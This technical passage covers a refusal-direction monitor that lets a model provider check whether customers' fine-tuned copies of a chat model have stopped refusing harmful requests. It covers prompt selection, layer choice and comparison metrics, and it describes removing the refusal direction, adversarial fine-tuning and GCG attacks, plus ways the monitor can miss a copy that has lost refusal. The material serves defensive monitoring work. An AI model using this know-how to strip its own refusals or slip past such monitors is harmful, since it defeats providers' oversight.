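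If the extraction and reading sets overlap, chance inflates the parent's harmful-harmless gap, because the direction partly fits quirks of the prompts it came from. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for estimating this effect. For Gemma 2 9B, it compares a direction computed from about 20,000 prompts with directions computed from only 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones. The average cosine over 100 draws was 0.96. If the large-sample direction is treated as exact and the cosine is $c$, the gap on the extraction prompts is about $1/c^2$ times the gap on new prompts of the same kind, or 1.09 times here. With 128 prompts of each kind, the excess would fall from 9% to about 2%. Fine-tuning can disturb the part of the gap due to chance, which makes a harmless copy seem to have lost some of its refusal.

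Overlap between the reading and evaluation sets can make the monitor seem to track compliance better than it does. Suppose a customer's data are full of questions about locks, and the copy now answers the lock-picking requests that appear in both sets. Those requests lower the average projection and raise the compliance rate together. The link between the two would be weaker on separate sets, which are the more relevant test because the provider wants to predict how the copy treats requests that nobody has tried.

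Splitting one collection at random removes the overlap but leaves both halves with the same style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's last-layer activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on Alpaca and a set of BeaverTails questions correctly classified 99.5% of held-out prompts from the same two sources. It classified only 29.0% of HarmBench's requests and 41.7% of AdvBench's as harmful. The provider should therefore take at least one evaluation set from a source it used for neither extraction nor readings. A later section covers how well the correlation with compliance holds when the prompts change in this way.

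### Harmful instructions against generic ones

The most common contrast is between harmful prompts from AdvBench or a similar collection and harmless prompts from Alpaca. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the method of Arditi and colleagues, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) uses 450 prompts each from AdvBench and Alpaca. A typical harmful instruction is to develop a virus that destroys data, and a typical harmless one is to say how many hours a person should sleep. Chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, which gives a large, clear gap between the two sets.

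However, the two kinds of prompt also differ in topic, phrasing and vocabulary, and may differ in length and punctuation. Arditi and colleagues print five sample instructions of each kind, and one of the harmful ones and three of the harmless ones end in a punctuation mark. These samples are too few to show whether the full sets differ, but such details can affect the readings. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stripped final punctuation before reading activations in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, because cosine comparisons are sensitive to small changes of format.

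Wang and colleagues tested which of these differences their classifiers had learned. A program that only counted words and short phrases separated most pairs of datasets with over 95% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama classifier labelled only 20.6% of the resulting AdvBench prompts as harmless, but 96.0% after GPT-4o had also rephrased them. Much of what the classifier had learned was therefore how people phrase requests in such datasets.

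These classifiers were support vector machines, which can exploit any feature that separates the training data, so a difference in means may depend less on phrasing. The removal and addition experiments also show that the direction found by Arditi and colleagues controls refusal, though it could reflect style as well. Comparing the parent and the copy on the same prompts cancels the part of the reading that comes from style, provided that fine-tuning doesn't change how the model handles that style. A customer who trains on thousands of terse commands may change it.

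A stable direction may also have little effect on refusal. Joad and colleagues used different rules to choose two sets of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the same collection, WildGuardMix. Removing one set's direction from Gemma 2 9B eliminated 1.8% of the model's refusals, while removing the other's eliminated 75.8%. The provider should therefore test by intervention whether the direction from its chosen prompts affects refusal.

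### Alarming words and harmless look-alikes

Words such as "bomb" and "kill" are common in harmful requests and can trigger a refusal on their own, so the choice of prompts should account for vocabulary separately. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separated the effect of alarming words from that of harmful content with four groups of 120 prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, with or without an alarming word. The harmless ones came from Alpaca and from XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). In a statistical model of the results, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 and alarming words by about 9.

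In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended a single alarming word, unrelated to the request, to 130 harmful prompts that eight models had all answered. This raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also appended matched pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", to 96 prompts, one word at a time, and computed the difference between each pair's activations just before the reply. The differences shared a common direction, and shifting activations along it raised or lowered refusal.

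This could cause false alarms. A publisher of crime fiction might train a model to write about stabbings and poisonings without refusing. The projection could then fall on every prompt that mentions stabbing or poisoning, even if the model still refuses real requests for help with a murder.

Harmless look-alikes help tell these cases apart. If the projection drops equally for harmful requests and for look-alikes with the same vocabulary, the model may only have become less sensitive to the words. If it drops only for the harmful requests, the words can't explain the change. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 machine-written prompts, including a subset of harmless ones that models often refuse and a separate set of harmful ones. It is best to take both the harmful and harmless prompts from the same benchmark, since pairing OR-Bench's harmless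 prompts with AdvBench would reintroduce a difference in style.

Someone should also read the prompts, because their labels are debatable. Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench's hard subset as harmless prompts, while *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* included 500 prompts from the same subset in a dataset for evaluating harmful content generation. A benchmark's age also matters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on ten public prompt collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated, so they have little room to show an improvement. They can still serve as controls, because the provider needs harmless prompts that the parent answers.

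### What neutral prompts can show

A neutral set contains everyday requests with nothing harmful or alarming in them. It is easy to assemble, and nobody has to handle dangerous material. The trait-space monitor uses a neutral set, while CANARY uses an unlabelled one. The section on alarm thresholds covers both methods.

The limits of neutral prompts are easiest to see with invented numbers. The table gives average projections for a parent and two fine-tuned copies.

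| Model | Harmful prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 8 | 2 |
| Copy C | 3 | 2 |
| Copy D | 5 | −1 |

Copy C has lost most of its reaction to harmful requests, but the neutral prompts don't show this. Copy D has moved down by 3 on everything. Neutral prompts show that shift, which may come from a change in tone or format, but they can't show that the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is still 6. They can therefore show that fine-tuning has moved the model along the refusal direction, but not whether a harmful request still produces the usual reaction.

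Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that readings on plainly harmless prompts are less informative. They measured how far each of about 70,000 words moved Qwen3.5 4B's activations along their direction, once on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse and once on harmless prompts that it almost always answered. The two rankings of words agreed only weakly (rank correlation 0.32). When they tested 40 words on new prompts that the model refused about half the time, the first ranking predicted the change in refusal with a correlation of 0.92 and the second with 0.55. The experiment changed words rather than the model's weights, but it suggests taking readings on requests close to the ones that matter.

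### Two kinds of refusal

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give reasons for the provider not to count a harmless look-alike as another example of refusal when the parent refuses it. They wrapped harmless, alarming and harmful texts in ordinary language tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment. If a model refused to translate an alarming sentence, they counted this as over-refusal, since the task itself was legitimate. They then computed two directions from the average activation on harmless prompts that the model had answered, one to the average on refused harmful prompts and the other to the average on refused harmless ones.

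In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the harmful-refusal and over-refusal directions was 0.41 at layer 17, so they overlapped only partly. Removing the harmful-refusal direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 65% to 20%, but over-refusals only from 55% to 25%. The over-refusal direction also varied with the task. Maskey and colleagues extended the tests to 12 tasks and three models, and calculated how much of the separate task directions a single best direction could capture.

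| Model | Harmful refusals captured | Over-refusals captured |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The contrast is large in Llama and small in the other two. On these extended data, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was also higher, at 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma 3. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.10 in a similar comparison in Gemma 2 9B. The two studies used different model versions and prompts, and estimates of the direction for refused harmless prompts are noisy because there are few such prompts. Both studies found a difference between the two kinds of refusal, but its size isn't settled.

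A provider should therefore sort the prompts by the parent's behaviour as well as by their label. Harmful requests that the parent refuses belong in the main score, and harmless look-alikes that it answers serve as controls. Look-alikes that it refuses need a separate score. Suppose 30 of the 100 prompts in a reading set are refused look-alikes, and fine-tuning stops the model from refusing them. If the projection falls by 4 on those 30 and stays the same on the rest, the average over the whole set falls by 1.2, and the monitor may raise an alarm even though the model has improved.

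If sorting keeps only the prompts that the parent refuses, the copy cannot refuse more of them than the parent does, so even random changes will tend to look like a loss of refusal. The provider can allow for this by taking readings from the known-safe copies that set the alarm threshold on exactly the same prompts.

Maskey and colleagues found that pooling tasks exaggerates the distance between refused and answered prompts, because activations cluster by task. If the harmful prompts in a reading set are mostly requests to write something and the harmless ones are mostly questions, some of the gap comes from the difference in task. The harmful and harmless prompts should therefore include each kind of task in similar proportions.

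### How many prompts

Computing a projection doesn't require sampling a reply, so running the same prompt through the same model again gives practically the same number. The sampling error comes from the choice of prompts. If the projection shifts have a standard deviation of $s$ across $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 2 units, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.2 units and a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 units. Halving the margin takes 400 prompts.

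As with compliance rates, much of this precision comes from giving both models the same prompts. Suppose projections vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 5 in each model, and the two models' projections have a correlation of 0.92. The standard deviation of the shifts is then √(25 + 25 − 2 × 0.92 × 25) = 2, so the standard error of the mean shift over 100 shared prompts is 0.2. It would be 0.71 if the provider read the parent on 100 prompts and the copy on a different 100.

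If the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, and the shifts for different wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the set is only as precise as about 33 independent prompts, and the standard error is 0.35. Adding prompts also can't reduce the ordinary variation between harmless fine-tunes, which the alarm threshold has to allow for.

Even a precise overall average can hide a serious change in one harm category. Suppose there are ten categories with ten prompts each, and a copy's projection drops by 3 units on requests about weapons and not at all on the others. The overall average drops by 0.3, which is within the margin of 0.4. Within the weapons category, the standard error is 2/√10, or 0.63, so the drop is nearly five standard errors. When the provider checks ten categories, it has to use a stricter cut-off than the usual two standard errors, because otherwise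 a copy with no real change would show at least one apparent change about 40% of the time. A cut-off of 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.8 units here, reduces that to about 5%.

One direction may also suit some categories better than others. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. Typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for harmful content were more similar to each other than that, but they weren't identical, so the same loss of refusal could lower the reading less in one category than in another. The categories that matter most to the provider should have more than ten prompts. With a standard deviation of 2, a category needs 64 prompts to bring its standard error down to 0.25.

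### The customer's system prompt

A customer's model usually runs with a system prompt that the customer wrote, so readings taken without it may not represent the model in use. As described earlier, deleting the default system prompt sharply raised compliance in the edited Llama-2 70B. The effect depends on the model. For the edited Qwen 7B, Arditi and colleagues measured 79.2% compliance with the system prompt and 74.8% without it.

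Zhong and Li show how much an assigned character could matter. They gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B system messages that told them to be compliant or the opposite, and computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference in activations. Adding this direction to Llama's activations at one layer cut its refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%; 42.2% of the replies complied, and most of the rest were incoherent. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine −0.18). Zhong and Li amplified the direction artificially, so an ordinary system prompt would probably have a weaker effect. Still, fine-tuning could make a model much more responsive to an instruction to do whatever the user asks, and readings under a generic system prompt might not reflect that change.

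The provider should therefore read both models twice, once under a standard system prompt and once under the customer's. Suppose the parent's average projection on harmful requests is 8 under the standard prompt and 6 under the customer's, while the copy's averages are 7.5 and 3. The projection shift is −0.5 under the standard prompt and −3 under the customer's. Comparing the copy under the customer's prompt with the parent under the standard one would give −5, which wrongly attributes to fine-tuning the 2-unit drop that the customer's prompt also causes in the parent.

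The second reading only doubles the number of forward passes, and the provider already has the system prompt if the customer's training examples include it. But customers can change the prompt after the check, so the result applies only to the wording the provider tested.

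## Choosing the layer and token position

After choosing the prompts, the provider has to choose the layer and token position at which to measure activations. A model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens has 160 combinations, each with its own difference-in-means direction. Some of these directions have almost no effect on refusal, and at some token positions the activations can look normal in a fine-tuned copy that has stopped refusing.

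### Selecting a direction by its effects

Arditi and colleagues compute a candidate direction for every layer and every post-instruction token, then test each one on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that they kept apart for this purpose. To avoid generating replies, they estimate refusal from the log-odds of a typical refusal token, the shortcut described earlier. They drop harmful instructions that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. Each candidate then gets three scores:

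- The bypass score is the average refusal log-odds on the harmful instructions after they remove the candidate from every layer and token. A low score means that the model has largely stopped refusing.
- The induce score is the average refusal log-odds on the harmless instructions after they add the candidate to the activations at its own layer. A high score means that the model has started to refuse them.
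- The KL score measures side effects. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions with and without the candidate. Zero means no change.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" discards every candidate direction with an induce score of zero or less, a KL score of 0.1 or more, or a source layer in the last fifth of the network. It then selects the remaining candidate with the lowest bypass score.

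The KL filter excludes directions whose removal damages the model, because a damaged model may also stop refusing. The depth filter excludes layers close to the output, where activations line up with particular words. Removing a direction there might only stop the model from writing "I" at the start of "I cannot". With 160 candidates and 96 test runs for each, selection requires about 15,000 forward passes. Arditi and colleagues report that this takes about an hour for their largest models, which have 72 billion parameters.

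The table gives their choices for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Layer | Share of depth | Token position | Bypass score | Induce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | Last | −4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | Fifth from last | −7.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Fifth from last | −9.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | Last | −12.2 | 6.9 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Fifth from last | −6.7 | 2.0 |
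| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | Last | −4.2 | 1.9 |

For Llama-3 8B, log-odds of −9.7 mean a refusal probability of about 0.006%, and log-odds of 7.7 mean one of more than 99.9%. For Llama-3 70B, the induce score means a refusal probability of only 53%, so its direction barely passed the filter.

This procedure does not establish that the projection at the chosen layer and token is a good measurement of refusal, because the bypass test removes the direction from the whole network, regardless of which layer and token the candidate came from. A provider should separately check that, in the parent model, the projection is higher on harmful requests the model refuses than on harmful requests it answers.

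### Shortcuts: a fixed depth or the widest separation

Some researchers fix the layer as a fraction of the model's depth. Zhong and Li, for example, took refusal directions at 36%, 62.5% and 75%. The layers Arditi and colleagues chose give little support to any single fraction. A rule of 62.5% would match two of their models exactly, but in Llama-2 70B it would pick layer 50 instead of 21. Even within the Llama-2 family, the fraction is 44% in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 26% in the 70B model. These are the best-scoring layers, however, and a neighbouring layer may do nearly as well.

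In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) used AdvBench prompts to compute a direction at each layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, then removed each direction and measured the fall in refusals. Directions from layers 7 to 10 had the largest effect. A provider using a similar model can pick a layer in this range and worry less about which of the four is best.

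Another shortcut is to choose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts are furthest apart. A common measure of separation is $d'$, the difference between the two mean projections divided by their pooled standard deviation. Suppose the means at layer 14 are 9 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and those at layer 24 are 30 and 12 with a standard deviation of 3. Then $d'$ is 4 at layer 14 and 6 at layer 24, so this shortcut leads to layer 24. But removing the layer-24 direction might barely change refusals, while removing the layer-14 direction eliminates most of them.

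This can happen because a model's activations contain much information that has no influence on whether it refuses. For instance, differences in style between the harmful and harmless prompts may be clearest at a layer that has little to do with refusal. Separation can also appear too early. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a 2025 paper that traces refusal through the layers, reports that activations for harmful prompts were already closer to the refusal direction than those for harmless prompts in early layers, and that their similarity to it rose steadily up to the layer that had supplied the direction.

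A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts at an early layer without controlling compliance there. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into components and removed the one for harmful content at three layers. This had almost no effect on compliance with harmful requests at layer 9, but it changed compliance at layers 20 and 31. At layer 31, it also changed the wording of the remaining refusals, from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. A monitor reading taken that late may therefore shift when fine-tuning on a customer's data changes only how the model words its refusals.

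Choosing the layer with the widest separation can still produce a useful direction. Maskey and colleagues chose layer 11 because refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones were clearly separated there, and removing that layer's direction eliminated most refusals of harmful requests. Separation is a reasonable way to shortlist candidates, but the provider should make the final choice by intervening on each one.

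Similar refusal directions can affect refusal differently in two versions of one model. Labunets compared successive training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of its chat training, the model already refused nearly all the test prompts. Its refusal directions closely matched those of the final model at every layer, and the difference in means was similar in size. Yet removing the direction reduced refusals much less at this checkpoint than at later ones. The stages differ in data and training method, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

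### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

To find out what each position encodes, the researchers computed the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused, and on harmless requests that it answered. They then took requests where the model's response didn't match their harmfulness, either harmful requests that it answered or harmless ones that it refused, and used cosine similarity to determine which average their activations were closer to.

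At the last request token, harmful requests fell mostly on the harmful side whether or not the model answered them, and harmless requests fell mostly on the harmless side. At the last template token, prompts were instead grouped by whether the model refused them. Harmful requests that it answered were close to the answered harmless ones, and harmless requests that it refused were close to the refused harmful ones. This grouping began in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. The researchers also tried the two tokens before the end of the request and all the template tokens after it. Only the last request token sorted prompts by harmfulness in all three models.

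Some of the contrast between the positions may come from the use of different, and perhaps milder, requests. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers added SORRY-Bench to find enough harmful requests that the models answered. Without the template's closing tokens, the models answered more, which made examples for the last request token easier to find.

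The steering experiments provide stronger evidence. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last request token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2, the average cosine between them was about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer for each direction, Llama-3 refused 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction (layer 9) and 100% with the refusal direction (layer 11). The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

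Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers designed a task in which they should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though it now judged the request to be harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

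The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to every token, including the template's. Even with this difference, opposite answers would be unexpected if the two directions represented the same thing. The researchers tested only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and caution that larger ones may differ.

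The harmfulness signal also varies more across kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the equivalent refusal directions. In the question task, subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed the answer to "No" on 32% of the hateful or violent requests, while subtracting the direction for their own category did so on 100%. A monitor that read the last request token would therefore need more than one direction to cover all its categories well.

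### What adversarial fine-tuning did to each signal

The researchers then fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. They obtained compliant replies by steering each model away from refusal, and trained on 50 to 400 of the resulting pairs of requests and replies. The fine-tuned models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data. The models' harmfulness score, which compares activations at the last request token with the harmful and harmless averages, barely changed however many examples the researchers used.

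A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how this affects the monitor. Suppose a provider takes readings at both positions, using a separate direction for each, in a parent model and in a copy that no longer refuses most of the requests the parent refuses.

| Average projection on harmful requests | Parent | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Last request token | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Last template token | 8.0 | 3.5 |

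A provider that measured only at the last request token would find a shift of −0.2 and pass the copy. The copy still represents the requests as harmful, but this no longer leads it to refuse. The mistake is easy to make in software, because if the code leaves out the template tokens that open the model's turn, the "last token" of the prompt is no longer the one just before the reply.

Reading the last template token reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The researchers computed a new direction at that position in the fine-tuned models, from harmless requests to harmful ones that the models now answered. Adding it to harmless requests still caused many refusals, though slightly fewer as the number of training examples grew. So some difference along a refusal direction survived even in models that complied. The experiment didn't measure how far the projection had fallen from the parent's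 level, which is the measurement needed to calibrate a monitor. It also used deliberately harmful training data, and ordinary customer data may affect the two signals differently.

The selection procedure does not always choose the last template token. For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the fifth-to-last token, immediately after the user's request. That token may not be the best place to measure refusal, so a provider using this model should also measure it at the last token, along the direction computed there.

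### Movement of the best layer and position

The best layer and token position for a fine-tuned model may differ from its parent's. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* applied the selection procedure to two parent models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and to five public models fine-tuned from them. Positions are numbered backward from the end of the template, so −1 is the last token.

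| Parent | Training data | Parent's layer and position | Copy's layer and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Medical | 14, −1 | 13, −5 |
| Llama-2 7B | Law | 14, −1 | 12, −2 |
| Llama-2 7B | Finance | 14, −1 | 12, −5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medical | 31, −1 | 21, −1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 31, −1 | 31, −5 |

The layer, the token position, or both changed in all five copies. The layer moved by only one or two in the three Llama copies, but by ten in the medical Gemma copy.

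Some of this movement may be noise. The procedure picks the best of many candidates using a few dozen validation prompts, so a tiny change can reverse the order of two that are almost tied. Selection can also give different results without any customer data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) selected a layer and position for each of twelve models, and removing each model's own direction doubled its vulnerability to plainly harmful requests. To compare all twelve at the same layer and position, the researchers then used layer 11 and the second-to-last token, the candidate that passed the filters in the most models. Their need for this rule suggests that the top candidate differed between models.

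The jump in Gemma may have a similar explanation. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, removing the harmful-content component worked at both layer 20 and layer 31 of the unmodified model, so layers 21 and 31 could both have been good candidates before fine-tuning. Repeating the selection on the parent with fresh prompts would show how often the selected layer changes by chance.

The restoration study also tested whether these differences matter in practice. It changed the weights of one layer in the medical Llama copy to strengthen a chosen direction, then attacked the model with GCG, an automated search for adversarial suffixes. Without the weight change, 31% of the attacks succeeded.

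| Direction strengthened | At the copy's layer (13) | At the parent's layer (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | 4% | 20% |
| Copy's | 25% | 27% |

The parent's direction worked better than the copy's own, and it worked much better at the copy's layer (13) than at layer 14. But layer 13 had only a small advantage against an attack that varies the decoding settings and omits the chat template. The parent's direction cut that attack's success rate from 18.4% to 10.8% at layer 13 and to 11.6% at layer 14. These results come from a single copy, and a layer that works well for strengthening refusal may not work well for measuring it.

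The same paper does report measurements at layer 13, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. At the last token, the separation $d'$ was lower in the copy than in the parent along the parent's direction, the copy's direction and a newly computed one. On harmful prompts, the layer's output along the parent's and the copy's directions was about a quarter lower in the copy than in the parent. Almost none of this drop came from changes to the layer's own weights, so it must have begun in earlier layers. The copy still refused all 100 direct requests in the study's standard test, so the weaker signal was compatible with normal refusals.

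They also found that their method would be strongly selective for harmful prompts along the parent's direction at the last token. At the fifth token from the end, which the selection procedure had picked for this copy, it would be hardly selective along either direction. This is a reason to keep reading the last token even if the procedure picks another one after fine-tuning. The next section covers the separate problem of whether the direction itself has rotated.

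A reading at layer 13 includes what earlier layers have added to the residual stream, but not changes in later ones. If a customer's adapter changes only layers 20 to 31, activations before layer 20 are identical to the parent's, so a reading at layer 13 shows zero shift however much the model's behaviour has changed.

### Fixing the place and scanning around it

Repeating the selection on each copy and taking the reading at the new best layer and position would tend to hide the loss the monitor is meant to detect, because the procedure picks the place where the copy's refusal mechanism still works best. The procedure also breaks down in the most serious cases, when a copy no longer refuses, because few harmful prompts pass the initial filter and there is little refusal left for any candidate to suppress.

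The provider should choose one layer and token position on the parent model before looking at any fine-tuned copy. It can repeat the selection with different prompts, then prefer a layer in the middle of a high-scoring range to an isolated layer with the top score. The last template token is the safer position if it passes the filters and scores nearly as well as the best one. The provider uses the reading at the chosen layer and position as the primary one and calibrates it against measured compliance.

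Scanning nearby layers then helps to detect movement. For Llama-2 7B, where the primary layer is 14, the provider could read layers 12 to 16, which include the best layers of all three copies in the restoration study. For Gemma 2 9B, a scan around layer 31 would miss layer 21, so the provider should add any distant layers that scored well in the parent. Reading a late layer may also reveal changes that happen after the primary one. One forward pass produces the activations at every layer, so the additional readings require almost no extra compute.

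At each layer and token position, the provider should use the direction computed from the parent at that same place. Raw shifts are not comparable across layers because activations usually grow with depth. If the parent's harmful-harmless gap is 6 at layer 14 and 12 at layer 16, a drop of 3 is half the gap at layer 14 but a quarter at layer 16. Dividing each shift by the spread of shifts at the same place among copies known to be safe puts the shifts on a common scale.

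The scan also gives each copy more chances to trigger a false alarm. Five layers and two token positions make ten readings, and the largest drop among ten will often look unusual even in a safe copy. Treating the readings as independent tests would usually make the threshold too strict, because activations at neighbouring layers share most of their content. The provider can run the same scan on its safe copies, record the largest standardised drop in each, and set the threshold from those values; the section on alarm thresholds gives the arithmetic. It must choose the layers, the token positions and the rule for combining readings before it reads a customer's model. Otherwise, someone could dismiss a real drop at the primary layer by pointing to a neighbouring layer that looks normal.

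## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent

With the prompts, layer and token position fixed, the provider has one projection per prompt from each model. The simplest comparison is between the two models' average projections. A lower average in the fine-tuned model can have several causes, and only some of them make the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Four measurements help distinguish these causes.

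### The four measurements

$P$ is the parent and $F$ is the fine-tuned copy. $H$ is the set of harmful reading prompts and $S$ is the set of harmless ones. For either model $M$, the projection on prompt $t$ is $p_M(t) = \hat{\mathbf{r}}_P \cdot \mathbf{x}_M(t)$, which uses the parent's direction for both models.

The projection shift on harmful prompts is the average of the prompt-by-prompt differences:

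$$\Delta_H = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\bigl[p_F(t) - p_P(t)\bigr].$$

It detects any movement of these activations along the parent's direction, whatever caused it. $\Delta_S$ is the same average over the harmless prompts.

The harmful-harmless gap of a model, $G_M$, is its mean projection on $H$ minus its mean projection on $S$. The change from parent to copy is

$$G_F - G_P = \Delta_H - \Delta_S.$$

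A shift that affects all prompts equally cancels out here, leaving the change in how differently the model reacts to harmful and harmless requests.

For the cosine and length ratio, the provider runs the extraction set through the copy and computes a new difference in means, $\mathbf{r}_F$, at the same layer and token. It then compares this vector with the parent's:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{r}_P \cdot \mathbf{r}_F}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_P\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}_F\rVert}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{r}_F\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{r}_P\rVert}.$$

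A cosine below 1 means that the direction has rotated. A length ratio below 1 means that the harmful and harmless averages have moved closer together. On the extraction prompts, the parent's gap is simply the length of $\mathbf{r}_P$, and the copy's gap along the parent's direction is $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_P \cdot \mathbf{r}_F$. Therefore

$$\frac{G_F}{G_P} = \rho\cos\theta.$$

If the gap has halved, the separation could therefore be half as large in the same direction, or just as large as before in a direction 60° away. The equation holds only approximately on a separate reading set.

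The share of refusals lost requires generated replies. The provider removes the recomputed direction from every layer and token of the copy, as Arditi and colleagues did with the parent's, and counts refusals of the same harmful requests before and after:

$$L = \frac{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}}.$$

This tests whether the fine-tuned model's refusals still depend on the refusal direction. When Maskey and colleagues ran one such test on Llama 3.1 8B, $L$ was 71%.

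Removing any vector might disturb a model, so the test needs a control, such as removing a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports this comparison for a behaviour other than refusal. In one run, removing the fitted direction cut the behaviour from 21 of 50 outputs to 9, while removing a random direction cut it to 19. In the other run, removing the fitted direction cut it from 23 to 5, while removing a random direction left it at 23.

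The removal test takes more work than the other measurements and is unreliable when a copy refuses few requests. If a copy refuses 6 of 100 requests and removal leaves 3 refusals, $L$ is 50%, but that figure depends on only three replies. A provider would probably run the test only on copies for which the other measurements disagree.

### A worked example

The following table gives invented readings for a parent and two fine-tuned copies.

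| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Shift on harmful prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 8 | 2 | – | 6 |
| Model A | 6.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 2 | −3 | 3 |

A monitor that flags any drop of more than 1 in the average projection on harmful prompts would flag both copies. But Model A's average fell by 1.5 on both harmful and harmless prompts, so the gap between the two averages is still 6. Model B's average on harmless prompts stayed at 2, and its gap halved.

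A change in style could produce Model A's pattern. The activation just before the reply carries information about how the reply will begin, including its tone and format. If a customer trains a model to open every reply with a cheerful greeting, training may add roughly the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to the activation on every prompt. Every projection then changes by $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_P \cdot \mathbf{c}$, which is zero only if $\mathbf{c}$ is perpendicular to the refusal direction. The vector cancels out of the difference in means, so recomputing the direction would give a cosine and a length ratio of 1.

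However, the unchanged gap doesn't prove that Model A is safe. Adding the refusal direction on every prompt leaves the gap at that layer unchanged, but Arditi and colleagues showed that it makes models refuse harmless requests. A large uniform fall in the projection might likewise stop a model from refusing. For example, if the parent refuses whenever the projection is above 4 and fine-tuning doesn't change this rule, Model A will answer a borderline request whose projection has fallen from 5 to 3.5. The provider should therefore record both the shift and the gap, and use measured compliance to determine how much a uniform shift matters.

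For Model B, the recomputed direction gives more information. If the cosine is 1 and the length ratio is 0.5, the copy separates harmful requests from harmless ones less strongly than the parent did. If the cosine is 0.5 and the length ratio is 1, it separates them just as strongly but along a different direction, and the removal test is worth running. If removing the new direction eliminates 90% of the copy's refusals, those refusals depend on a direction that has rotated, and measuring along the parent's direction underestimates the separation. If removing it eliminates only 5%, the copy refuses by some other means.

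### Making the two sets of readings comparable

The subtraction isolates the effect of fine-tuning only if nothing but the weights differs between the two runs. Fine-tuning software may save a modified chat template with the fine-tuned model, so the provider should format each prompt once and send the same tokens to both models. Both models should also receive the same system prompt, including when the provider repeats the readings with the customer's system prompt.

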